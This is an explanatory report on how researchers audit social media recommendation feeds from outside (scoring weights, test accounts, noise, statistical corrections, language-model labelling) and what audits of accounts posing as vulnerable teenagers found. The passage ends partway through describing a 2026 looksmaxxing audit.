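# Auditing recommendation algorithms from outside to protect vulnerable users: methods and limits

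## How recommendation feeds work and what an auditor can see from outside

A feed is the sequence of posts or videos that a social media platform selects and orders for one user. Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X (formerly Twitter) and YouTube build their feeds with recommender systems, programs that predict how a user will respond to each available item and rank the most promising first. The companies mostly guard the details as trade secrets. Researchers, journalists, campaigners and regulators who want to know what these systems show a thirteen-year-old, or someone with an eating disorder, therefore test them from outside. An outside audit is a systematic test of a ranking system by people who can see only what users see, not its code or internal data. What auditors can learn depends largely on how a feed is built, because only some of the steps leave traces on the screen.

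### From the pool of posts to the screen

A single platform can have several recommendation algorithms. In *Auditing Recommender Systems*, a policy brief on how to carry out such audits, Meßmer and Degeling (2023) count at least six YouTube features that recommend something, including the homepage, autoplay and the Shorts section. Each has its own development team and objectives, so an auditor has to choose which one to test. The algorithms follow a broadly similar order of steps across platforms, though.

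A recommendation feed starts with the pool of available posts. Users upload about 500 hours of video to YouTube every minute, according to Meßmer and Degeling, and automated moderation scans new material before it can appear in any feed. If a video passes the scan on TikTok, the platform first shows it to a small number of users, because the system has no data yet for matching it to users.

A quick first selection then cuts the pool down to a list of candidates. YouTube's developers describe using several methods to retrieve a few hundred videos from the whole collection. One method matches topics, and another picks videos that people have often watched together with the current one. The documentation that X (2026) published with its code in May describes two sources, recent posts from accounts the user follows and a search across the rest of the platform. For the search, the system turns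 the user's history and each post into lists of numbers, then retrieves the posts whose lists best fit the user's. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from accounts the user has blocked or muted.

X's model next estimates how likely the user is to take each of fifteen actions on each remaining candidate. These include liking, replying, sharing, watching a video and lingering on the post, as well as pressing "not interested", muting, blocking and reporting. X's engineers say they have removed every hand-written feature from this step, so the model works from the user's past engagement. On video platforms, much of the information comes from watch time. Meßmer and Degeling describe a shift, led by TikTok, from feeds based on whom a user follows to feeds based on what holds the user's attention. They point out that this gives users fewer ways to intervene,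 since unfollowing an account changes little.

The system combines the predictions into one score for each post:

score = w₁ × P(action 1) + w₂ × P(action 2) + w₃ × P(action 3) + …

Here P is the predicted probability that the user takes the action, and w is the weight the company gives that action. X published its weights in August 2026. According to Social Media Today, which drew on a Business Insider reporter's reading of the code, the weight was 20 for copying a post's link, about 5 for a reply, 0.5 for a like, −43 for "not interested" and −234 for a report. Each weight multiplies a predicted probability, although the article describes the weights as points per action. If the predicted chance of a report is one in a thousand, the post loses 0.234, whether or not the user reports it.

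This example applies the formula to three invented posts in a video feed that scores four actions: liking, sharing, watching to the end and choosing "not interested". The weights for liking, sharing and "not interested" are X's from August, where sharing uses X's weight for copying a link. The weight of 1 for watching to the end and all the probabilities are also invented.

| Post | Watch to end (1) | Like (0.5) | Share (20) | "Not interested" (−43) | Score |
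|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diary of a five-day fast | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.020 | 0.008 | 0.781 |
| Football highlights | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.535 |
| Friend's birthday clip | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.504 |

The diary scores 0.70 + 0.025 + 0.40 − 0.344 = 0.781 and comes first, although the user is six times as likely to like the birthday clip. For a second user who is identical except for a 2% rather than 0.8% chance of pressing "not interested" on the diary, its score falls to 0.265 and it drops to last place. Nothing in the formula refers to fasting, health or age. The diary comes first for the first user because that user is likely to watch it and unlikely to press "not interested".

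Before showing the feed, X lowers the scores of posts by authors who appear repeatedly, adjusts the scores of posts from accounts the user does not follow, and selects the highest-scoring posts. A final filter then removes deleted posts, spam, violence and gore, even if they ranked highly.

The model uses whatever the user does next to make its later predictions. If someone watches the fasting diary to the end, the model will probably predict a higher chance that they will watch the next video about fasting, and the cycle can repeat. Users can counter this with negative feedback. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?*, on the code that Twitter released in 2023, welcomed the high weight on such feedback because it lets people teach the system what they don't want. But this only helps users who want less of the content, and a person with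 an eating disorder may not.

The choice of signals strongly affects what a feed shows. After Facebook added emoji reactions in 2016, it weighted them five times as heavily as a like. Critics blamed the change for spreading misinformation and violent content, and Meßmer and Degeling report that users received less of that material when Facebook reversed it. X has had similar trouble with replies. A 2026 study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, summarised in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), found that X's feed put engagement above everything else. X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, responded that the reply prediction had been the largest source of ragebait (posts that provoke anger to get a response), and that X had since greatly reduced ragebait by multiplying that prediction by 15 for friends' posts.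 Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (2026) included Bier's response, and its reporter remarked that their own feed suggested otherwise, though one person's feed cannot settle the dispute.

### What leaves a trace on the screen

An auditor controls what goes into an account and can record what comes out. Most of what lies between is out of sight.

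| Part of the system | An outsider can observe | An outsider cannot observe |
|---|---|---|
| The account | The age, searches, follows and watch time that the auditor supplies | The traits that the system infers from them |
| Pool and candidates | Posts that a search turns up | The full pool, and the candidates that lost |
| Scoring | The order of the items | The predictions and, on most platforms, the weights |
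| Filters | Nothing directly | Which posts the filters removed, and why |
| The feed | Every item on the account's own screen | Other users' feeds |

*Auditing Algorithms* (Metaxa, Park and colleagues, 2021), a survey of outside audits, describes algorithmically curated content as changeable and short-lived, so auditors have to record what they can see of a feed as it appears.

An auditor also gets only limited information about the weights from the order of the items. In the example above, the diary, the football and the birthday clip would appear in the same order if the company ranked by watch probability alone, so the auditor could not tell from that order whether shares counted heavily or not at all. To find out, the auditor would have to vary the accounts' behaviour and observe how the feed changes.

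X is a partial exception because it has released its core ranking code, filters and weights. Keith Coleman, its vice-president of product, told TechCrunch that outsiders can run some of the systems themselves, according to an excerpt in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. Pensler's *Auf GitHub* reports that the stated aim is to let people audit and criticise the code. This helps, but auditors can learn less from code alone than it might seem. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) observes that nobody will find a line instructing the program to discriminate. An algorithm may behave badly only when it runs on particular data, and expert programmers have disagreed in public about what a published part of Reddit's ranking code does. In the Leibniz Institute for Media Research's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, Gregor Wiedemann found an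 earlier X release less transparent than it looked. Older versions had openly shown a preference for Elon Musk's posts, whereas a large neural network now controls the selection.

Published weights also go out of date quickly. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a thread by Mick, a private user who follows each release, lists five successive values for "not interested" between August and December 2026, from −43.2 to −55.72. X also lets people download the labels it has put on their account or posts, but only if they have posted at least ten times in the past month. A test account that only watches, as a lonely teenager might, therefore couldn't download them.

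### Who counts as a vulnerable user

In these audits, a vulnerable user is someone whose age, health or circumstances make them more likely than others to be harmed by some content or design. Writers disagree about where the vulnerability comes from.

Laws tend to define vulnerability by personal characteristics, such as age, disability, gender, ethnic origin and sexual orientation, and give extra protection to people who have them. In *Vulnerable by Design*, a 2024 workshop paper, Nyhan, Griffith and colleagues object that this makes the user's traits look like the cause of harms that a system's design produces. They adopt the legal theorist Martha Fineman's idea that vulnerability is part of the human condition and isn't limited to certain groups. For example, many people can watch dieting videos without harm, but a person with a diagnosed eating disorder may be harmed by being shown too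 many. The legal texts they examined (the European ones were still drafts) do not explicitly count that person as vulnerable. They also cite research that links excessive video streaming to recommendations combined with loneliness, low self-esteem or poor self-control, none of which appears on the legal lists.

The objection is a good one against the lists, but it is less helpful as a general definition, because if every user is vulnerable, the term no longer helps an auditor decide whose feed to examine first. The paper is also a conceptual argument and offers no measurements. Still, the two views lead to different tests. An auditor who locates vulnerability in traits will set up accounts that differ in declared age or gender. An auditor who locates it in the interaction will keep the age fixed and vary what the accounts watch, since users don't usually enter a diagnosis in their profiles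 and the system relies mainly on their behaviour. For a question about eating disorders, the second test is probably closer to how the feed works.

### Four claims that reports run together

A newspaper report that a platform "pushes self-harm videos at teenagers" may be based on any of four claims, and each needs its own evidence.

- Self-harm videos exist on the platform. A search can establish this, and a single video is enough.
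- The feed showed such videos to an account. A recording of the feed establishes this, and the auditor can state it as an exposure share: 12 items out of 200, say, or 6%.
- The ranking system raised their share. This takes a comparison with what the same account would have received under some stated alternative, and the choice of alternative is contentious, since even a chronological feed is not neutral.
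- A person came to harm by watching them. No recording of a feed can show this; it takes evidence about the person.

Any one of these claims can be true while another is false. A girl may be harmed by a video that a classmate sent her, without the ranking system playing any part. An account used to search for self-harm videos every day may get a feed full of them even if the system adds nothing beyond what was searched for. A ranking system may also triple the share of some content from a very small base without anyone being harmed.

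Sandvig and colleagues give an early example of the difference between exposure and a systematic effect. In 2012, some YouTube uploaders, nicknamed "reply girls", marked their videos as responses to popular topical clips so that the site would recommend them to the same viewers. One such recommendation to one viewer could have many causes. An auditor can draw a conclusion about the recommender only from a widespread pattern, which takes many observations to establish.

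Meßmer and Degeling break a vague risk, such as harm to "mental well-being", into four elements that auditors can consider separately. They developed this method for the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European law that makes large platforms assess and reduce risks. In their example, the elements are an affected person (a young adult in a personal crisis), a harm (excessive exposure to self-harm content), a part of the platform (the timeline's recommender) and a wider impact (more mental health crises among young adults). An outside audit can test the exposure, but they say it must be combined with sociological or psychological research to study effects beyond the platform.

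### The types of audit and where they come from

The word "audit" here comes from tests for discrimination and has little to do with accounting. In the 1970s economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed audit studies to detect racial discrimination in housing. In a later version, researchers send employers equivalent CVs under names such as "Emily" and "Lakisha" and compare the replies; because the qualifications match, a consistent difference points to the name. Sandvig and colleagues proposed in 2014 to do the same to internet platforms. They saw one large difference. The housing studies estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general, whereas an audit of a search engine or a feed has a single company as its target, and the company is likely to fight back. They set out five designs:

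- In a code audit, researchers examine the ranking code itself, so this is not an outside audit in the strict sense.
- In a noninvasive user audit, they collect from ordinary users what the platform showed them, through surveys or, more reliably, through automatic capture.
- In a scraping audit, a script sends the platform repeated requests and stores the answers, as a journalist at *The Atlantic* did to count Netflix's 76,897 micro-genres of film.
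- In a sock puppet audit, programs operate test accounts that imitate users and differ in the factor under study.
- In a crowdsourced audit, paid or volunteer testers carry out set tasks on the platform and hand over the results.

Sandvig and colleagues thought the crowdsourced design was the most promising and expected legal trouble to rule out sock puppets in most important cases. Auditors of social media feeds have nevertheless come to rely mainly on test accounts and on data donation, in which users hand over their own platform records. Data donation resembles the noninvasive user audit and shares its main weakness. The records show what real people received but rarely show why, because nobody varied anything. Test accounts let the auditor change one factor at a time, but no real person uses them.

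## How an audit with test accounts is run

An audit with test accounts tests a suspicion, for example that a video app shows children too much dieting content, by comparing accounts that differ in one known respect. Reliable measurement is difficult because two identical accounts rarely see the same feed, and thousands of recorded videos may come from only a handful of test accounts.

### From a question to a persona

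An audit question must specify a feed, a kind of content and the users to compare. For example, an auditor can test whether the main feed of an account with a declared age of 13 contains a larger share of dieting videos when the account lingers on them, but "Is TikTok bad for girls?" is too vague to test. In KInIT's *AI Auditology D3.1 Audit scenario co creation methods* (2026), a project document from a Slovak research institute, the auditor first turns the question into an abstract scenario, which lists the users and their actions, and then translates the scenario into a script for one platform. Data on real users help settle details such as how many videos an account should watch or skip.

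A test account's persona consists of what the account declares and what it does. In *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok*, Xue, Corso and colleagues (2025) created ten accounts with a declared age of 13 and ten with a declared age just over 18, because TikTok treats users under 18 as youths. Each account watched 88 videos a day in four sessions, close to the median of about 90 that earlier research had found among users. In *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) ran three accounts for each of the ages 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden.

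Interests are harder to set up than ages. In *An Empirical Investigation of Personalization Factors on TikTok*, Boeker and Urman (2022) gave each persona a list of hashtags, such as "football", "cat" and "minecraft", and had it like or rewatch videos that carried them. Some of their results were unclear, and they suggest one possible reason is that these hashtags were so popular that they may have appeared just as often for accounts with no interests. A narrow interest is easier to detect, but fewer real users share it.

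### Setting up and running the accounts

Each account needs its own birth date, email address or phone number, and location. Platforms infer location from the internet address, so Saffari and Pierri routed each account through the country they were studying. Otherwise, TikTok tended to serve content for the place where the computer was. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used machines physically in the country. It ran YouTube in an isolated browser and used each test account only once, so that nothing from one run could affect the next.

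The auditor then fixes a rule for what the account watches or likes. In the basic set-up in *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues, 2025), an account scrolled through 250 videos per session and watched each to the end or for two minutes, whichever came first. Accounts assigned an interest watched matching videos up to four times. The rule has to give the platform a stronger signal about the target content than about everything else, but Mosnar and colleagues found earlier audits whose accounts had watched the videos of interest for less time than the rest.

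"Passive scrolling" can mean different things. Xue and colleagues' program waited 10 to 20 seconds between videos, while Saffari and Pierri's moved on after half a second to a second. At the faster pace, an account hardly watches anything, so its feed is closer to what TikTok shows someone when it has little information beyond their age and location. TikTok has far more information about a real thirteen-year-old who uses the app.

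Either a person or a program can operate the accounts. A person can use the phone app as a teenager would and deal with unexpected pop-ups, but will probably be inconsistent in how long they watch each video. Harpenau, Abbasi and Wiewiorra (2025) add in *A cross-domain framework for auditing algorithms* that manual operation is likely to take more effort and scale less well. A program applies the same rule to every video on every account, but it can break when the platform changes its page layout, as happened to Mosnar and colleagues a few times during a single study. Boeker and Urman combined the two methods by creating the accounts and completing the login checks by hand, then using a program to scroll.

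Most of these programs use the platform's website because the phone app is harder to automate, but this can spoil a result. After their audit, Mosnar and colleagues used European data protection law to request the records that TikTok held on their accounts. The watch histories matched the programs' activity almost exactly, but for most accounts the likes and follows were missing. They were also missing for ordinary accounts used only on the website, while likes and follows made in the app appeared as expected. An auditor who compared likes with watch time on the website might therefore conclude that likes barely matter, when TikTok had never registered them. Auditors can easily check for this by requesting the data after the run.

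Platforms also look for automated accounts, which adds another source of error. TikTok banned five of Mosnar and colleagues' accounts towards the end of the audit and 15 more afterwards, and in Italy it banned accounts so quickly that no audit was possible. Bans may bias the comparison if they remove more accounts from one group than the other. A platform might also treat accounts it suspects are automated differently without banning them, which is harder to notice. Saffari and Pierri could not rule this out for their own accounts.

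### Control accounts and the noise level

A control account is identical to the persona account except for the factor under test. If the persona account lingers on dieting videos, the control account watches them for as long as any other video. Both declare the same age, connect from the same place and start at the same time. Boeker and Urman ran each pair side by side on one computer, about 20 times per scenario. The runs have to be simultaneous because the supply of videos changes from day to day. If a crash diet becomes popular on Tuesday, an account that ran on Monday won't be shown it, whatever its persona.

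Identical accounts still receive different feeds. *Measuring Personalization of Web Search* (Hannák, Sapieżyński and colleagues, 2017, an extended version of a 2013 paper) traces several causes of such noise in search engines. The index changes constantly, data centres hold slightly different copies of it, and companies test new versions of the search engine on some users. Earlier searches can also affect later ones. When the researchers searched from Boston for "hawaii" and then for the clothing chain Urban Outfitters, Google's results included the chain's shops in Hawaii. TikTok adds further variation to its feeds by deliberately mixing in unfamiliar material.

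The noise level is how much the feeds of two identical accounts differ when nothing was varied. Boeker and Urman measured it with 11 control scenarios in which neither account interacted with its feed. Between 66% and 70% of the posts differed, depending on how many they collected. Suppose that a persona and its control account differ in 80% of their posts, and that two control accounts differ in 66%. Then:

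difference credited to the persona = D(persona, control) − D(control, control) = 80 − 66 = 14 points

Without the subtraction, the persona's effect would appear nearly six times as large. Boeker and Urman likewise subtracted the 35% of posts that identical accounts had in common from the overlap they measured between accounts. Some pairs in different countries then scored below zero, meaning that they shared fewer posts than identical accounts normally do. The noise level must be measured again in each audit. Mosnar and colleagues, who compared hashtags rather than posts, found an average similarity of only about 10% between two identical accounts.

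Noise always makes two feeds look less alike, but it can push an exposure share up or down. The auditor therefore subtracts the control account's share and checks whether the remaining gap is larger than the gaps between identical accounts, which can be wide. Among Xue and colleagues' ten passive accounts aged 13, the median harmful share was about 2%, but one account reached about 14% and another 25%. An auditor who had run only the account at 25% alongside one adult account would have reported a large age difference that the other accounts do not support.

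### Recording, labelling and measuring

For each item, the program stores its position, the time, an identifier, the creator, the caption and the hashtags. Some recorders read the data the platform sends to the browser, which may include videos the account never reached, because TikTok's website loads about 30 posts at a time. The auditor also has to decide what counts as an item. About a quarter of the videos shown to Mosnar and colleagues' accounts were advertisements. If 12 of 200 items are harmful, leaving out 50 harmless advertisements raises the exposure share from 6% to 8%.

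People or programs then label each item using a written definition, which has to suit the question. Saffari and Pierri took 13 categories of harm from TikTok's own guidelines and divided them into content that TikTok prohibits for everyone and content, such as gambling, that it restricts to adults. This division matters for a test of age protection because only the adult restrictions should produce a difference between the ages.

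Three measures are common. In an account's feed of n items, of which h are harmful, the exposure share is

E = h / n

The time to the first harmful item is

The time from the start of the run until the first harmful item appears is T = t(k), where k is that item's position.

If an account sees no harmful item in a 60-minute run, the auditor should record "more than 60 minutes". Leaving the account out would make harmful content seem to arrive faster than it does. Since T, the time to the first harmful item, depends on a single item, one mislabelled video can change it greatly.

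The Jaccard similarity between two feeds A and B is the number of different items that appear in both, divided by the number that appear in at least one:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Two feeds of 200 videos with 50 in common have a Jaccard similarity of 50 / 350, or 14%. The score is 0 when the feeds share no items and 1 when they contain the same items, in any order. It doesn't measure harm, since two feeds made up entirely of fasting diaries can score 0. Auditors can compare hashtags instead of videos, but the result then depends heavily on what they count as a match. In Mosnar and colleagues' location test, control accounts were 25–38% similar by the Jaccard measure, but 80–90% similar when two videos needed to share only one hashtag, or part of one, to match.

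### A worked example: declared age and lingering

Suppose an auditor runs four groups of accounts. Half declare an age of 13 and half an age of 25, and within each age, half linger on dieting videos and half do not. These are the invented exposure shares for dieting videos:

| Declared age | Does not linger | Lingers | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 4% | 30% | 26 points |
| 25 | 3% | 22% | 19 points |
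| Difference | 1 point | 8 points | 7 points |

In the first column, declared age makes a 1-point difference for accounts that show no interest in dieting. An auditor who compared only those accounts would report that the feed treats both ages alike. In the "Lingers" column, age makes an 8-point difference between accounts that follow the same lingering rule. Lingering itself has by far the largest effects in the table, with rises of 26 and 19 points at the two ages.

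The figure that bears on child protection is the 7 points in the corner, the difference between the two rises:

(30 − 4) − (22 − 3) = 26 − 19 = 7 points

A safeguard that works for minors should weaken the system's response to a child's lingering without changing the adult's feed, so the rise should be smaller for the 13-year-old than for the adult. If the lingering 13-year-old's share had stopped at 10%, for example, the rise would have been 6 points, compared with 19 for the adult, and the corner figure would have been 6 − 19 = −13. The invented result shows no sign of such a safeguard.

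These results are weaker evidence that the system treats children worse than adults. Lingering multiplied the share by 7.5 for test accounts with an age of 13 and by 7.3 for those with an age of 25, which is practically the same. The rise is larger for the child accounts only if the auditor subtracts the starting share from the final one instead of dividing.

The audit needs all four combinations of age and lingering. Comparing only a 13-year-old who lingers with a 25-year-old who does not would give a difference of 27 points, with no way to tell how much of it came from age.

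### Why the accounts are the real sample

An auditor who labels 1,130 videos from each of six accounts has 6,780 labelled videos, but they are not a random sample. Once an account's feed has turned towards dieting, the auditor learns little new about that account from its next hundred videos, and little about what a seventh account would see. If 25% of the videos are harmful, the usual formula for a random sample gives a margin of error of about 1 percentage point, which is therefore too small.

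The design effect measures how much this repetition costs:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of videos per account, and ρ (rho) measures how much more alike two videos from the same account are than two from different accounts. It is 0 if the account makes no difference, and 1 if each account sees either only harmful videos or no harmful ones. If the average share of harmful videos is 25%, even a ρ of 0.05 would typically put individual accounts about 10 percentage points above or below that average.

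- The design effect is 1 + 1,129 × 0.05 = 57.45.
- The effective sample is 6,780 / 57.45, or about 118 videos.
- The margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.25 × 0.75 / 118), or about 8 points.

The factor of 1.96 assumes plenty of independent accounts. For six, the standard correction replaces it with 2.57, and the margin grows to about 10 points. This table shows what happens when the auditor collects more data, or spreads the same number of videos over more accounts:

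| Accounts | Videos per account | Total videos | Effective sample | Corrected margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1,130 | 6,780 | 118 | 10.2 points |
| 6 | 2,260 | 13,560 | 119 | 10.2 points |
| 12 | 1,130 | 13,560 | 236 | 6.2 points |
| 30 | 226 | 6,780 | 553 | 3.8 points |

Doubling the number of videos per account barely increases the effective sample, which can never exceed 6 / 0.05 = 120 with six accounts and this ρ.

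In the dieting example, six accounts of this kind in each group would put a margin of about 12 points around the corner figure of 7, which is the rise at 13 minus the adult rise. The auditor could conclude that lingering raised the share at both ages, but not that it raised it more at 13. The auditor could still rule out a safeguard that held the rise at 13 to half the adult rise, because the corner figure would then be −9.5, which is outside the interval of about −5 to 19.

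Ibrahim and Girmay (2026), in *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok*, show how badly an analysis can go wrong without this correction. They followed political creators' accounts rather than test accounts, but the statistical problem is the same. They recorded the views of 2,753 videos from 67 accounts every hour to find out whether TikTok held back one side of a dispute. Successive readings of the same video were nearly identical, so the design effect was about 180. When they treated every reading on Israel and Palestine as independent, the gap between the sides had a p-value of about 10⁻¹⁴⁶. (The p-value is the probability of a gap at least that large if the side made no difference.) With one value per account, the p-value was 0.81. They then randomly assigned the accounts to sides 3,000 times, which removed any real effect. The test on pooled readings was still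 significant 95% of the time, against 4% for the test on accounts.

The simplest sound test for an audit with test accounts uses one number per account. The auditor calculates each account's exposure share, repeatedly shuffles the persona labels among the accounts, and counts how often the gap between the groups is at least as large, in either direction, as the real one. With three accounts in each of two groups, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so even a perfect separation between the groups gives a p-value of 2/20, or 10%, which is above the conventional 5% threshold. With four accounts per group, the p-value can be as low as about 3%.

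An audit also needs to measure how much its accounts differ. Saffari and Pierri recalculated their search-phase margins by resampling whole accounts first and then videos. Most margins hardly changed, so accounts of the same type evidently saw similar shares. But three accounts per type are few for judging this, and the range Xue and colleagues found, from about 2% to 25%, suggests that accounts of the same type don't always see similar shares.

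### Language models as users and as labellers

A scripted account follows crude rules. One account in a Wall Street Journal investigation watched videos with tags such as "depression" or "sad" twice and everything else once, according to *Auditing TikTok's Recommender System with Sock Puppets* (Aarne, 2022), a master's thesis that tried to repeat the investigation. Few people have only one interest, and Aarne warns that if test accounts behave very differently from humans, the findings may not apply to human users.

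Auditors have begun to let language models choose the accounts' actions instead. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) ran 1,120 accounts on X for 24 days in November 2024. They wrote 14 personas from census data and a survey-based classification of political types. For each post, their program sent the text and a description of the persona to OpenAI's GPT-4o, which chose whether to like the post, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

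The design separates a user's attributes from behaviour. A real 20-year-old and a real 60-year-old differ in both, so a difference between their feeds could come from either. Morosini and colleagues gave each persona 80 accounts with the same description, and so the same way of choosing. Twenty served as the baseline. The others showed X a different age, gender or location, with 20 accounts for each change. In their notation,

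Δ = E[Y | S = s₁, π] − E[Y | S = s₀, π]

where Y is an outcome such as the share of toxic posts, E[Y] is its average, S is the attribute that the platform can see, and π is the fixed way of behaving. A script with fixed rules can separate the two as well, as in the dieting example. The language model contributes more varied behaviour, which can respond to posts that no list of hashtags anticipated.

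Most average effects of the visible attributes were close to zero. Two of 18 were significant at the 5% level, but neither was after correction for the number of tests. For individual personas, 26 of 252 effects were significant, about twice the 13 expected by chance, and they differed in direction. Joint tests also rejected the hypothesis that the attributes had no effect on any persona. But each group had only 20 accounts, so the researchers treat these differences between personas as exploratory, which seems right.

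Language models add errors of their own. Morosini and colleagues point out that a constant bias in GPT-4o's choices cancels when they compare two groups with the same persona. A bias that depends on the content may not cancel. For example, if the model avoided posts about self-harm that a depressed teenager would read, every account might receive too few of them, which could hide a real difference between the groups. The program also required the model to do something active at least once every five posts, which may be more than many users do.

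The time an account spends on each post is a more serious problem for video apps. In this audit, that time depended on how long GPT-4o took to process the post, so it did not reflect interest. Mosnar and colleagues found that watching was the strongest influence on TikTok's feed, so such delays would send a false signal there with every video. *PersonaAct* (2026), which proposes personas built from several kinds of data, criticises earlier simulated users for relying on text and missing the images and sound that hold people's attention in short videos.

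Language models have also made labelling cheap. Saffari and Pierri collected 36,971 videos and had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash label a sample of about 6,000 for roughly $50. They first compared four models' labels with those of native speakers on 300 videos. Gemini did best when it received eight still frames with the caption and a transcript, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was only 0.42. People also find the task hard. The three Italian speakers who labelled 100 videos for Xue and colleagues reached a kappa of 0.45 among themselves. They agreed with GPT-4o on 59% of the videos it had flagged as harmful from their descriptions alone.

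The measured harm rate also depends on the form of the input. Saffari and Pierri got rates 3 to 12 percentage points higher when they gave Gemini the whole video instead of eight frames, and they could not tell which rates were more accurate. Gemini's safety filter refused about 1% of the items. Refusals were most common for videos from searches for nudity, so the audit undercounts some of the most explicit material. Even in the worst case, refusals and unreadable answers changed the main rates by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

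Labelling errors distort exposure shares in a predictable way. Suppose a model catches 80% of dieting videos and wrongly flags 10% of all others. Then:

measured share = 0.8 × true share + 0.1 × (1 − true share)

In the earlier example, the measured share would be 12.8% instead of the true 4% for the 13-year-old who does not linger, and 31% instead of 30% for the one who lingers. The difference between them would shrink from 26 points to about 18. An auditor who knows both error rates can reverse the calculation, but the rates have to come from a hand-labelled sample that resembles the rest of the data. When Saffari and Pierri made a similar correction for each country, the estimated harmful share for 40-year-olds in France rose from at most 32% to about 49%, which put France above Italy. If the model makes more mistakes with one language or age group than another, its labels can make two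 equally harmful feeds look different.

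## What test accounts posing as vulnerable users were shown

Since 2021, journalists, campaign groups and universities have run accounts that imitate sad, anxious or dieting teenagers, mostly on TikTok. In most of these audits, the feed soon filled with the kind of video the account lingered on, and some of those videos broke the platform's rules. The headline figures are hard to compare because the accounts behaved differently and the auditors counted different things as harmful.

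### Early audits, 2021 to 2024

The Wall Street Journal's 2021 investigation *Inside TikTok's Algorithm* became a model for later audits. It ran more than 100 automated accounts and gave each one interests that the account revealed only through what it watched. One account, set up as a user in Kentucky, lingered on sad videos. After 224 videos, or 36 minutes of viewing, 93% of what TikTok showed it was about sadness or depression. TikTok replied that real people have more varied interests than a bot, which is true of this account. A sad video doesn't necessarily break any rule, so the 93% figure measures how narrow the feed became and gives little information about prohibited material.

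*Deadly by Design* (Center for Countering Digital Hate, 2022) tested eight TikTok accounts with a declared age of 13, two each in the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and Canada. In each country, one account had a random female username and the other had a username containing "loseweight", because earlier research had found that people with eating disorders often choose such names. For 30 minutes, a researcher watched each video about body image, mental health or eating disorders for ten seconds and liked it, and skipped all other videos immediately. TikTok recommended suicide content within 2.6 minutes and eating disorder content within eight. The "loseweight" accounts received three times as many videos about eating disorders, self-harm or suicide as the other accounts, and 12 times as many about self-harm and suicide alone. TikTok replied that the accounts did not behave like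 real people.

Eight accounts are too few to support the campaign group's conclusion that TikTok targets the most vulnerable teenagers with more harmful content, though the username may well matter. The group ran no identical accounts, so it could not estimate how much feeds differ by chance. The viewing rule also makes chance differences grow, because an account that happens to receive a self-harm video early on likes it, which gives TikTok a reason to send another. A shuffling test that swaps the two usernames within each country has only 2⁴ = 16 arrangements, so even if the "loseweight" account received more harmful content in all four countries, the p-value could not fall below 2/16, or 12.5%.

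The headline of an Associated Press story in The Star, *TikTok boosts posts about eating disorders, suicide* (2022), went further than the audit's evidence. "Boosts" implies amplification, but the audit had no baseline without the ranking system to compare with.

Amnesty International's *Driven into the Darkness* (2023) used more accounts and ran them for longer. More than 30 automated accounts posed as 13-year-olds in Kenya and the United States, and people operated three more by hand in Kenya, the Philippines and the United States. It found that after five to six hours, almost half the videos were about mental health and potentially harmful, roughly ten times the volume that accounts with no interest in mental health received. The comparison makes this better evidence than the username test, although it shows the effect of the accounts' interest, not their age. In reply, TikTok pointed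 to its rules against content that promotes suicide or self-harm. In Amnesty International's *Dragged Into the Rabbit Hole* (2025), teenage test accounts in France that showed an interest in sadness received depressive content in under an hour and videos that romanticised suicide within three to four hours.

In *Recommending Toxicity*, Baker, Ging and Andreasen (2024) of Dublin City University studied what TikTok and YouTube Shorts show boys about masculinity, using five blank phones for each platform. On each platform, one 16-year-old and one 18-year-old account looked for gym, sports and gaming videos. Another pair looked for the "manosphere", meaning anti-feminist influencers such as Andrew Tate, and the fifth account looked for nothing in particular. On TikTok, toxic videos made up 0–2% of the first 50 shown to each of the four active accounts, and 58–88% of the last 50, after 400 videos.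 The gym, sports and gaming accounts averaged 36.6% toxic content, slightly more than the 32.5% for the manosphere accounts. With only one account of each kind per age, that difference means little, but the results suggest that a boy can get a lot of this content on TikTok without looking for it. The summary report gives no figures for the accounts that looked for nothing in particular, which would have been the natural comparison, and includes no response from either company.

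### Six accounts posing as boys worried about their looks

The campaign group behind *Deadly by Design* now calls itself the Center for Countering Digital Harm. On 19 November 2026 it published *The Looks Trap*, an audit of how TikTok responds to boys who are unhappy with their appearance. The audit focuses on looksmaxxing, an online trend in which young men try to make themselves as attractive as possible. Their methods range from exercise to starvation diets, unregulated drugs and "bone smashing", in which people hit their own faces to try to reshape the bone.

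The researchers registered six accounts as 13-year-old boys in the United States, the United Kingdom and Ireland and scrolled for two hours, according to Faisal (2026), in *TikTok Pushed Looksmaxxing and Self-Harm Videos*. They collected 6,781 recommended posts. Pixel Magazine's *TikTok afoga falsos teens em vídeos de looksmaxxing e autoagressão* (2026) lists four kinds of video that the accounts paused on and liked:

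- harmless videos about workouts and supplements
- general looksmaxxing videos, with terms such as "mogging" (outdoing someone in looks)
- videos with clearly harmful practices, such as starvation diets
- videos about suicide and self-harm

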